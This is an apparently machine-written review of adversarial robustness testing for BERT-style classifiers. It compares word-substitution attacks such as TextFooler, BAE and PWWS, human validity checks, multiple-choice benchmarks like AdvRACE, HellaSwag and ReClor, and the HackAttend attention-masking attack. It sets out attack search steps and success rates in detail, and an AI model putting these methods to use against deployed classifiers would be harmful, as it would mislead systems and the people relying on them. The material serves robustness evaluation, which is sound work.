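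The same group then looked for stricter settings that people would accept. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90 between word vectors. Morris and colleagues report TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. Keeping the word threshold at 0.90, they generated altered texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This figure applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. It may not suit TextFooler's Universal Sentence Encoder, which can score the same pair differently.

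TFAdjusted uses TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and also rejects altered texts that fail LanguageTool's grammar check. The table compares the two attacks on BERT-base. Morris and colleagues collected ratings of how well the altered texts preserved meaning only for the three review datasets.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
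|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

A Yelp classifier with 97% clean accuracy would keep a robust accuracy of about 92% under TFAdjusted.

The ranking of tasks by robustness also changes with the constraints. IMDB is the hardest of the five to attack under TextFooler's rules but the second easiest under the strict ones, while Yelp goes from third easiest to hardest. Gaps of a point or two could be chance on samples of about 1,000 items, but the gap between IMDB and Yelp is far larger. Anyone who ranks tasks by robustness therefore has to state the constraints used.

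Most of the fall in attack success comes from the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. A better search recovers little of the loss. Under the strict rules, a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts, succeeded on 12.0% of MR items, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search. It used about 4,400 queries per item, while TextFooler's search used 27.

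Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, agree that TextFooler's rules are too lax but object to the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98. Those are the similarities at which people agree on average, so the thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept at lower similarities. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT-base at several intermediate settings, on Yelp reviews under 80 words and on AG News, which contains news items sorted into four topics.

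| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The 0.5 and 0.88 in the second row are TextFooler's own settings, but the original program succeeds on 85.0% of AG News items and 90.5% of Yelp items. Its success rate is higher because its sentence check compares each new version with the version just before it, so a series of small changes can each pass while the text moves far from the original. Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original. On AG News, that correction alone lowers the success rate by about 60 percentage points, with the same thresholds.

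### How many successful attacks keep the meaning

Hauser and colleagues also estimated what share of successful attacks are valid, which they define as containing only substitutions that preserve the meaning. They examined four attack methods: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its substitutes from the dictionary database WordNet. For each method, five workers rated each of 100 substitutions, shown in a window of 11 words, on a scale from 1 to 7. A substitution passed if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". The share that passed was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

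Most attacks change several words, and one bad substitution spoils the text. If a share q of substitutions pass, and a share p(i) of attacks change exactly i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler, with q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, falling to 5.8% for two words, 1.4% for three and 0.3% for four. Suppose that 10% of attacks change one word, 16% change two, 24% change three and the rest change four or more. This split is hypothetical, but it matches Hauser and colleagues' finding that 26% of TextFooler's successes on Yelp training reviews changed only one or two words. The one-word attacks then contribute 2.4 percentage points, the two-word attacks 0.9, the three-word attacks 0.3 and the others at most 0.2, so just under 4% of all attacks are valid. The published estimates are about 4%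 for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. They probably are not, since some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few. This clustering would make the 1.4% estimate too low. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts received only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, 24% of three-word attacks would be valid.

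Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high. Their first reason is that all the attacks except PWWS choose the final substitution for its similarity to the original, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Accounting for this would lower the estimate for attacks with several changes, because unequal chances have a smaller product than equal chances with the same average. But in a one-word attack the only change is the final, milder one, so its chance of being valid is probably above the average of 24%. One-word attacks supply most of the total, so accounting for the milder final change may raise the overall estimate. Their second reason is that readers are less likely to accept several changes together, even when each is acceptable alone. This is plausible, but they assume it without measuring it. Neither reason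 deals with clustering, so 4% is better read as a rough figure than as an upper limit.

The estimate also does not measure the share of items on which a fair attack could fool BERT. TextFooler stops at the first version that flips the label, so a text with an invalid attack may also have a valid one that TextFooler never tried. TFAdjusted searches for valid attacks, so its figure of 5% to 15% is the better guide to how often one exists.

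Much of the damage to meaning comes from poor lists of substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made when attacking a BERT classifier on AG News. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of another sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". TextFooler's word vectors did worse, because among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. This test is harsh, since WordNet leaves out many words that would fit the context. Hauser and colleagues' raters, by comparison, accepted about a quarter of TextFooler's substitutions.

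### What readers notice

Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, had reported much more favourable results after asking two native speakers to judge 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. Human labels for the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. On a similarity scale where "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0, the altered sentences averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR sentences came from an attack on a recurrent network, so only the SNLI figures concern BERT.

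The similarity scores are doubtful because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people asked how similar two sentences are tend to call them similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Crowdsourced answers also need care more generally. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, and the researchers had to add a note to the instructions.

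Label agreement has held up better. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The attacks targeted sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and judged whether a computer had altered it. The table compares their answers with Hauser and colleagues' ratings of single substitutions.

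| Text | Substitutions that keep the meaning | Reviews that people labelled correctly | Reviews that people thought altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Both studies rank the four attacks in the same order, but they lead to very different conclusions about TextFooler. Most of its substitutions change the meaning, yet people label the reviews it alters almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference is not statistically significant. "Gargantuan character interaction" does not mean "great character interaction", but a reader may still take it as praise. If an altered review only has to convey the same sentiment to a reader, most of TextFooler's successful attacks are fair tests, but BAE's are not, because people label the reviews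 it alters with accuracy little better than chance.

These figures cover only sentiment texts of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose the texts to represent small and large changes equally, which attacks in normal use would not do. They found that changing a larger share of words made a review more suspicious and less faithful to the original, but had no detectable effect on whether people labelled it correctly. Their results also cast doubt on automatic grammar checks. Participants thought 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. TFAdjusted's perfect grammar score therefore means only that LanguageTool found no new errors.

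### Attackers with other requirements

Not every attacker has to satisfy all four constraints. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind as long as the content survives. A spammer or propagandist has to get a message across but may not care about clumsy phrasing, and style hardly matters when no person reads the text. For such attackers, TFAdjusted understates the danger. A phisher, however, has to avoid awkward wording because it could give the email away.

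BERT-base can still be fooled under strict rules for altering text. TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier's prediction went from negative to positive. An attacker who can choose which texts to submit needs only the 5% to 15% of attacks that still work.

Testing only altered versions of the original test sentences may also miss weaknesses that show up on similar sentences. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) first rewrote SST-2 test sentences into other natural sentences, which could mean something different, and then replaced a single word with a synonym. In one example, changing "film" to "movie" did not change a classifier's answer for "a deep and meaningful film" but flipped it for a nearby sentence that ended in "moving film". They attacked classifiers, including a small transformer, that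 other researchers had trained to resist word substitution. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 23.0% to 71.6% of test sentences. For about 96% of test sentences, Zhang and colleagues found a nearby sentence, on average 1.3 words different, for which a single synonym flipped the classifier's answer.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and hard to reproduce. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked ChatGPT and three English teachers the same questions about AG News titles altered by attacks on BERT-base, using 100 pairs of original and altered titles for each attack. When rating how well the meaning was preserved, on a scale of 1 to 5, the teachers gave TextFooler an average of 1.88, PWWS 1.85 and BAE 3.02. ChatGPT gave them 2.06, 2.49 and 3.71. Both rated BAE highest, but ChatGPT rated all three attacks higher than the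 teachers did. BAE's average would have met a pass mark of 3.5 on ChatGPT's ratings but not on the teachers'. To check that ChatGPT understood the task, Chiang and Lee also gave it pairs of identical titles, and it rated all of them 5.

BAE's top result here is surprising because it came last in the studies by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The teachers compared whole news titles, while Hauser and colleagues' raters looked at a highlighted word, and the datasets also differed. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that there are no standard settings for such measurements. In its small check on financial news, 59% of the texts from a paraphrasing model trained to attack kept their label, compared with 50% of those from the strongest rival attack. Before that training, the paraphraser kept the label every time but fooled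 the classifier about an eighth as often.

ChatGPT in early 2023 was far weaker than current models, so newer models may not be as lenient. A tester who wants to use one should still compare its judgments with people's on some of the texts first.

### A checking procedure

1. Decide who will read the altered text and what it must still achieve, and choose the constraints to match. For a sentence-pair task, require that the correct label stays the same, because a change that is harmless elsewhere can alter it.

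2. Compare every altered version with the original text, not with the previous version. Report the thresholds and the name of the sentence encoder, and give the success rate at two or more levels of strictness.

3. Draw about 100 successful attacks at random and mix them with unaltered items. Ask people who have not seen the originals to label them all. The error rate on the unaltered items shows how many mistakes to expect without any attack.

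4. If the meaning must survive as well, show each pair with the changes highlighted and ask whether they preserve it. Include a few pairs with obvious answers, such as "good" and "bad", to catch careless raters. A language model can rate the rest once its answers match those of people on a shared sample.

5. Multiply the success rate by the share of attacks that passed. If an attack succeeds on 70% of items and 60 of 100 sampled texts pass, the corrected rate is 42%, give or take about five points. Report both rates, and run the attack again with the constraints built into the search, since it may find valid versions of texts that failed the check.

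## Testing classifiers that choose among answers: commonsense, dialogue and logic

An attacker has more to edit in a multiple-choice item than in a film review, because the item has a passage, a question, a correct option and wrong ones. But an edit is also more likely to change the correct answer. Changing one word of a law school admission question can do this, while a negative review usually stays negative after a few clumsy substitutions.

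### What an attacker can edit

BERT-base scores each option in a separate run, so the part that an attacker edits determines which scores can move.

| Part edited | Scores that can change | What must stay true for a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | All options | The passage supports the correct option and no other |
| Question | All options | The question asks for the same thing |
| Correct option | The correct option only | It is still the best answer |
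| Wrong options | The edited options only | Each is still worse than the correct option |

HellaSwag items have no separate question. An attacker has the most freedom when changing a wrong option, because any other wrong answer can replace it. There is much less freedom to change the correct option, since a small shift in meaning may make it false.

Logic questions are especially easy to break with small changes in wording. In one ReClor item that Yu and colleagues work through, the passage argues that if the purpose of laws is people's happiness, we have a basis for criticising them, and concludes that if this is not their purpose, we have no such basis. The correct description of the flaw is that the argument mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Changing "if" to "only if" in the premise would make the conclusion follow, so that answer would no longer be correct. Replacing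 "sufficient" with "necessary" in the answer would make it nonsensical, but a program could easily suggest this substitution because the two words appear in such similar sentences.

According to another passage, children cannot learn to read an alphabetic language without learning how letters represent sounds, and many children taught by the "whole-language" method do learn to read. The correct option is therefore that some of these children "are not prevented" from learning how letters represent sounds. Without the "not", the option is unsupported. One wrong option is that the method "invariably" teaches children that speech breaks into sounds. Yu and colleagues reject it because the passage refers only to many children. If an attack changed "invariably" to "often", the item might have two defensible answers.

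The meaning of a question can depend on one verb. In ReClor's test set, 9.4% of questions require finding what would strengthen an argument, and 11.3% require finding what would weaken one.

### Word replacement on DREAM and ReClor

Liong and colleagues ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack against ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers on DREAM and ReClor. They report no word-replacement results for HellaSwag. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies, and the query counts are averages over the first 100 successful attacks.

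| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | TextFooler | 64.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% | 90.7 |
| DREAM | BERT-Attack | 64.7% | 3.8% | 94.1% | 64.3 |
| ReClor | TextFooler | 51.8% | 0.8% | 98.5% | 170.4 |
| ReClor | BERT-Attack | 51.8% | 2.0% | 96.1% | 103.8 |

On ReClor's 500 validation questions, these percentages correspond to 259 correct answers before either attack, 4 after TextFooler and 10 after BERT-Attack. The two attacks differ by only six questions.

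The difference is much larger on DREAM, possibly because BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. Li and colleagues chose this method so that the new words would fit the sentence, but a word can fit a dialogue and still change the facts. In the DREAM item where tomorrow is Christmas Day, the man's birthday is in two days. If BERT-Attack replaced "two" with "three", which fits equally well, the birthday would move from 26 to 27 December. The 27th is also among the options, so a classifier that switched to it would be right, but the program would count the switch as a successful attack.

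The published results don't show how often this happened. Liong and colleagues do not say which parts of an item the programs could edit, and they report no human check of the altered items. Hauser and colleagues estimated that nearly all such attacks change the meaning, but they studied reviews and news, where people can often still work out the right label from a distorted text. A distorted logic question may no longer have a right answer. The table therefore shows how easily a program can change BERT-base's answers on these tasks, but edits that preserve the right answer could succeed much less often.

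### AdvRACE: misleading sentences and new wrong options

Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) had people check the altered items in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, consists of four altered versions of the test set from RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese middle and high school students. Each version has 4,934 questions, and each question comes with a passage and four options.

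In one item, a boy called Everett tries to persuade Mr Hanson, a town councillor, to fund a skateboard park. The four versions change it as follows.

- **AddSent** inserts two misleading sentences into the passage. To write one, the program swaps the nouns and numbers in the question for similar ones, replaces one other word with its antonym, and attaches a wrong option. If it finds nothing to replace, it inserts "not". Here, one new sentence has a Zimmerman trying to dissuade a Mr Morrison from building an art centre.
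- **CharSwap** swaps two neighbouring letters inside important words, so that "persuade" becomes "perusade". It changes 7.1% of the words.
- **Distractor extraction** replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage, such as "build the ramps". To find them, Si and colleagues inserted the correct answers into the training passages and trained a model to locate them. In the test passages, where the exact answer is absent, the model picks out the phrases that look most like one.
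- **Distractor generation** replaces the wrong options with new ones from a text-generating model, such as "buy the old school".

Annotators answered 50 questions from each version and could mark a question as unanswerable. They judged at least 98% of each sample answerable. This test used BERT-Large, not BERT-base.

| Test set | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | ALBERT-xxLarge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
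| Original RACE | 68.5% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 100% |
| AddSent | 25.5% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| CharSwap | 48.8% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 94.0% |
| Distractor extraction | 32.9% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
| Distractor generation | 56.3% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 93.9% |

Adding two sentences about other people reduces BERT-Large's accuracy to chance. Using phrases extracted from the passage as wrong options is nearly as damaging, and the effect is easier to interpret. The passage, question and correct option stay the same, so the correct option's score does not change. Accuracy halves because BERT-Large gives higher scores to phrases it has seen in the passage.

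These results are not comparable with those of Liong and colleagues, because the AdvRACE texts are the same for every model, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack search for the weak points of one classifier. The fall in accuracy is also not an attack success rate, because new options can turn wrong answers into right ones.

Si and colleagues also tried word replacement on RACE but left it out of the benchmark. They searched for substitutions that fooled RoBERTa, limiting the search to save time on the long passages. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.7%, while BERT-Large's accuracy on the same texts fell only from 68.5% to 64.2%. Paraphrasing the passages reduced BERT-Large to 59.4%, but annotators found 15 of 50 paraphrased items unanswerable, 13 of them because key information had disappeared, so the original answer key may not be valid for automatically paraphrased passages.

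An answer option can mislead a model even if it does not come from the passage. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) found that BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa consistently favour certain options on RACE, even ones irrelevant to the question. Inserting these options could reduce the models' accuracy from human level to chance, but did not clearly affect human readers.

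### Nonsense options and missing passages

A model that favours options sharing words with the passage may choose one that makes no sense. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, tested this on DREAM, RACE and several other datasets, again with BERT-Large.

The model was fine-tuned on intact questions, then tested on items with scrambled text added. On DREAM, its accuracy was 62.8% without interference. Appending the question and wrong options to the passage in scrambled word order lowered accuracy to 42.0%. Replacing each wrong option with a scrambled sentence from the passage lowered it to 30.6%, which is below chance.

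In one example, a story about ordering pizza comes with an odd question about when "they" brought a total of $38.25, and the right option is "when pizza delivered". Si and colleagues built a nonsense option one word at a time, using words from another sentence and the original wrong option. Adding the word "number" cut the probability of the right option from 79% to 46%, probably because the question contains a number. After the last word was added, the model gave the nonsense option a probability of 90%.

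The model does not always choose scrambled options, however. Adding the correct answer to each wrong option and scrambling the result raised accuracy on DREAM to 76.1%. Replacing the wrong options with scrambled copies of the correct answer lowered it to 41.2%, but some items in that test probably had several right options, because DREAM's options average five words and scrambling an answer of one or two words may leave it readable.

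In a second set of tests, the same researchers instead removed or scrambled the passages, the questions or both in the training data. They then fine-tuned BERT-Large on the altered data and tested it on intact items. RACE has a middle school part and a high school part.

| Training data | DREAM | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.8% | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| Passage scrambled | 46.8% | 63.2% | 56.6% |
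| Passage removed | 41.9% | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Question scrambled | 50.5% | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| Question removed | 62.2% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Both scrambled | 41.2% | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| Both removed | 41.5% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Even a model that saw only the answer options in training beats chance on all three. A preference for the longest option does not explain this, since always choosing the longest would score 34.3% on DREAM and about 29% on RACE.

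Word order in the passage matters more on DREAM than on RACE. With intact training data, BERT-Large scores 29.5 points above chance on DREAM. Scrambling the training passages reduces that gain to 13.5 points, or 46% of the original. On RACE, 75% of the gain remains for the middle school questions and 80% for the high school ones. The DREAM questions seem to matter little in training, since removing them lowers the score by less than a point. Yet scrambling them lowers it by 12 points, perhaps because the scrambled questions taught the model something misleading about intact ones.

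The training results from Si and colleagues show that BERT can learn much of the task from data from which a person would learn almost nothing about reading. They also conclude that BERT can solve these tasks without correct word order, but the training results don't quite establish that, because the test passages were in the right order and the model could still have used it.

### How Zellers and colleagues chose HellaSwag's wrong endings

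Answer options written by a program are often easy to spot. Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on AdvRACE's options without the passages or questions. It picked the correct one 73.8% of the time among extracted options and 83.7% among generated ones, compared with 39.8% among RACE's original, human-written options.

Zellers and colleagues had found the same weakness in SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. BERT-Large got 86.7% on SWAG, close to people's 88%. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the preceding scene, it still got 74.8%. Scrambling the words of each ending while keeping the scene lowered accuracy by less than ten points. With the scene removed and the endings scrambled, accuracy was 60.4%, where chance is 25%. These percentages do not apply to HellaSwag.

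HellaSwag was an attempt to remove such cues by adversarial filtering. Each round goes as follows.

1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of BERT-Large on the training part to tell the real ending from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, replace the machine-written endings that this copy rejects easily with others from a large stock.
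4. Start again with a new split, and stop when the model's accuracy no longer falls.

The filter only works if the stock contains convincing endings. When the language model used for SWAG wrote the endings, BERT-Large's accuracy on video captions never fell below about 75%. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model released in 2018, it fell below 30%. On WikiHow articles, accuracy rose with the length of the endings, settling at about 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, a length at which people still found the task easy.

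Some machine-written endings were so realistic that people initially scored only 60% on the filtered video captions. To fix this, workers read six endings per item, one of them real, and any false endings they rated as realistic were replaced with new ones. After several rounds, human accuracy on the captions reached 94%.

BERT-base scored 45.7% on the caption items in the final test set and 37.7% on the WikiHow items. It did better on kinds of activity that appeared in its training data (42.8%) than on new ones (38.3%). BERT-Large scored 47.3% overall, even though it had served as the filter. One of its errors was on an article that advises blaming technology for unfinished homework. BERT-Large gave 61.5% to an incoherent ending about a laptop and a high-speed flight, and 29.1% to the correct one, which says that most people, including the teacher, have had setbacks because of technology.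 Zellers and colleagues attribute the mistake to the technology words in the wrong ending.

The difficulty of such a dataset depends on the model that filtered it. When BERT-base filtered the WikiHow endings instead, BERT-Large got 63% of the resulting items right. That experiment omitted the human checks, but it suggests that filtering removes the cues that the filtering model can detect and may leave others that a stronger model can use.

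Filtering also does not guarantee good items. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a case study of HellaSwag, argues that nonsensical text undermines a test of commonsense, especially when it appears in the prompt or the correct answer. It makes the same argument about items that a model can answer from the plausibility or grammar of the endings alone. Whether an attack on a nonsensical item succeeds or fails, the result is weak evidence about commonsense, so a tester should read a sample of the original items as well as the altered ones.

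### ReClor's easy and hard questions

Yu and colleagues split ReClor's test questions into easy and hard ones instead of filtering the dataset. To find the easy ones, they trained five models on the answer options without the passages or questions: GPT, GPT-2, and the base versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They trained each model four times from different random starts. A test question counted as easy if at least one model got it right all four times.

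A model guessing at random would get a given question right four times in a row with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, which is about four questions in 1,000. BERT-base got 234 right all four times. At least one of the five models did so on 440 questions. These became the easy set, and the other 560 became the hard set.

Each cue is weak on its own. Correct options average 23.1 tokens and wrong ones 21.8. The word most associated with correct options, "motive", appears 23 times in the training options. About 65% of those appearances are in correct options, while 25% of all options are correct.

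| Model or group | Input | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Passage, question, options | 47.3% | 71.6% | 28.2% |
| BERT-base, trained on RACE first | Passage, question, options | 49.5% | 68.9% | 34.3% |
| BERT-Large | Options only | 42.4% | 69.3% | 21.3% |
| BERT-Large | Question, options | 43.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
| BERT-Large | Passage, question, options | 49.8% | 72.0% | 32.3% |
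| Graduate students | Passage, question, options | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Giving BERT-Large the passage and question as well as the options adds less than three points on the easy questions and 11 on the hard ones. The students did somewhat better on the hard questions, but only ten students took part, with ten questions each, so that difference may be due to chance.

BERT-base's hard-set score of 28.2% may slightly understate its reasoning ability. The split put questions with helpful cues in the easy set, so the cues left in the hard set point to wrong options more often than they otherwise would. BERT-Large, given only the answer options, scores 21.3% on the hard set, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that reasons a little but also follows these cues will score lower there than it would by reasoning alone. These results are still weak evidence that BERT-base reasons well.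 Training on RACE first raised its hard-set score by six points, so some of the weakness may come from ReClor's small training set of 4,638 questions.

Yu and colleagues divided only the test set, but Liong and colleagues attacked classifiers on the development set, so the published figures do not show how many of the answers that TextFooler changed had depended on cues in the options. A tester could find out by training an options-only BERT-base with four random seeds and dividing the development questions in the same way.

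### Rewording that keeps the logic, and rewording that changes it

The attacks described so far use edits that should not change the answer. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would pass many such tests, so a logic test also needs edits that should change the answer. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) is a benchmark with both kinds of edit. Its items are short, artificial sets of facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

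One item states that Charlie is tall and gives the rule "If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind", so the statement "Erin is kind" is true. Changing the condition to "tall and round" makes the answer unknown, because the item doesn't state that Charlie is round. The answer stays true if the condition becomes "tall or round", or if the rule becomes the equivalent "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall".

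Sanyal and colleagues tested RoBERTa-Large, three sizes of the language model T5, and GPT-3, but not BERT. They measured performance by weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each label and weights the labels by frequency. After fine-tuning on similar items, RoBERTa-Large scored 1.00 on new items of the same kind but 0.47 on groups of items that included small logical changes, where people scored 0.88. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.61. Negation was the hardest operator for both the models and people.

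Much of the difficulty was in recognising unprovable statements. When Sanyal and colleagues removed every item whose answer was "unknown" from training and testing, RoBERTa-Large's score on the logical changes rose from 0.47 to 0.83.

The models handled equivalent rewordings better. RoBERTa-Large scored 0.93 and 0.94 on two tests that merged a pair of rules into one. Its score on the reversed form with two negations is uncertain because the paper gives 0.79 in one table and 0.40 in another for what appears to be the same test. People scored 0.81.

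For BERT-base, these results suggest that it would be useful to pair any attack on a logic task with a matched set of edits that reverse the correct answer, such as removing a "not" that the answer depends on. A classifier that keeps its answer under both the attack and these edits has not shown robustness.

Rewording still causes errors in much larger models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, their "mini" versions and two Qwen3.5 models with questions about the order of people in a line of 4 to 1,024. The premises give the order of neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question is about the two people at the ends. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, and the Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off.

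Shuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every premise in the opposite direction, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. These errors need not be failures of long reasoning, because the person at the front appears in only one premise, and that premise alone is enough to answer the question.

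Average accuracy can hide most of this instability. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original items and 72.0% of the reworded ones right, but in 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one version right. Its accuracy barely changed because rewording removed about as many errors as it caused. The same could happen with BERT-base on any fixed set of altered items, so testers should compare answers item by item instead of comparing average accuracies.

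High-effort reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 77.1% to 99.9% on the original items and from 82.6% to 99.4% on the reworded ones. The benefit of reasoning was smaller in a separate test with 2,048 people and a different mix of wordings, where accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original items but only 65.0% on the reworded ones.

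## Switching off attention inside the model

Replacing words in a logic question can change its correct answer. HackAttend, an attack by Liong and colleagues, avoids this problem by leaving the passage, question and options unchanged. Instead, it switches off a small share of the attention units in BERT-base and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Since the correct answer stays the same, any switch away from it is an error.

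HackAttend is a white-box attack that requires reading the model's gradients and inserting a custom mask into its computation. A user who can only submit text could not run it, and someone with enough access to a deployed classifier to run it could simply overwrite the output. Liong and colleagues present it as a way to understand the model, not as an attack for real-world use. Its success rates measure how sensitive the classifier's computation is to small internal changes, and there may be no text that would produce the same changes.

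### How the search works

For an item that the classifier gets right, the search runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier and compute its loss, which is higher when the right answer gets a lower probability. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the attention mask.
2. Rank the 12 layers. Mask all the heads in one layer, run the classifier, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls. Repeat for each layer. Any layer whose removal flips the answer goes to the top.
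3. In the highest-ranked layer, mask the 12 heads one at a time and rank them in the same way.
4. In the highest-ranked head, mask the 1% of attention units with the largest gradients and run the classifier again.
5. If the answer is now wrong, stop. Otherwise go on to the next head, and after the last head to the next layer. The attack fails if no permitted head is left.

At full scale, the program may try all 12 heads in all 12 layers, for a total of 144 masks. The "half-scale" version tries the top six heads in each of the top six layers, for a total of 36 masks, a quarter of the full number.

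Liong and colleagues illustrate the 1% limit with an input of 15 tokens. Its attention matrix has 15 × 15 = 225 units, and 1% of that is 2.25, so the program masks two. If the two largest gradients belong to the units that link token 1 to token 5 and token 9 to token 3, then in that head token 1 can no longer attend to token 5, nor token 9 to token 3. Each token's attention shifts to the other 14 tokens, and the other 13 rows of the matrix do not change. The matrix, and therefore the limit, grows with the square of the input length, so the limit is nine units for 30 tokens and 156 for 125 tokens.

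In some heads, the gradients are too close to zero to rank the units usefully, so the program ranks them by their attention weights instead. Liong and colleagues credit this fallback to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), but the proxy in that paper is itself a gradient, the average size of the change in loss as a head is turned down. The HackAttend paper doesn't report how often the program needed the fallback.

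### Why gradients find damaging masks

The algebra of the softmax shows why a gradient often predicts the effect of masking a unit, even though a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and masking adds minus infinity to the unit's score.

Take one row of an attention matrix. Let a_l be the weight that the row's token gives to token l, and let g_l be the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises on its own. If m_l is the mask entry added to the score before the softmax, then

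∂L/∂m_l = a_l (g_l − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ_j a_j g_j

The gradient is large when the token gets a lot of attention and its effect on the loss differs from the row's average. Masking l alone multiplies every other weight in the row by 1/(1 − a_l). If the loss responded to the weights in a straight line, it would change by

−(∂L/∂m_l) / (1 − a_l)

This is an approximation because the real loss is not linear, but it means the gradient contains most of the information needed to predict the effect of masking a single unit.

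The table works this out for a row with three tokens, using invented values.

| Token | Weight | Effect on loss, g | Mask gradient | Change in loss if masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotional | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.32 | +0.64 |
| inconsistent | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.23 | −0.33 |
| wildly | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.09 | −0.12 |

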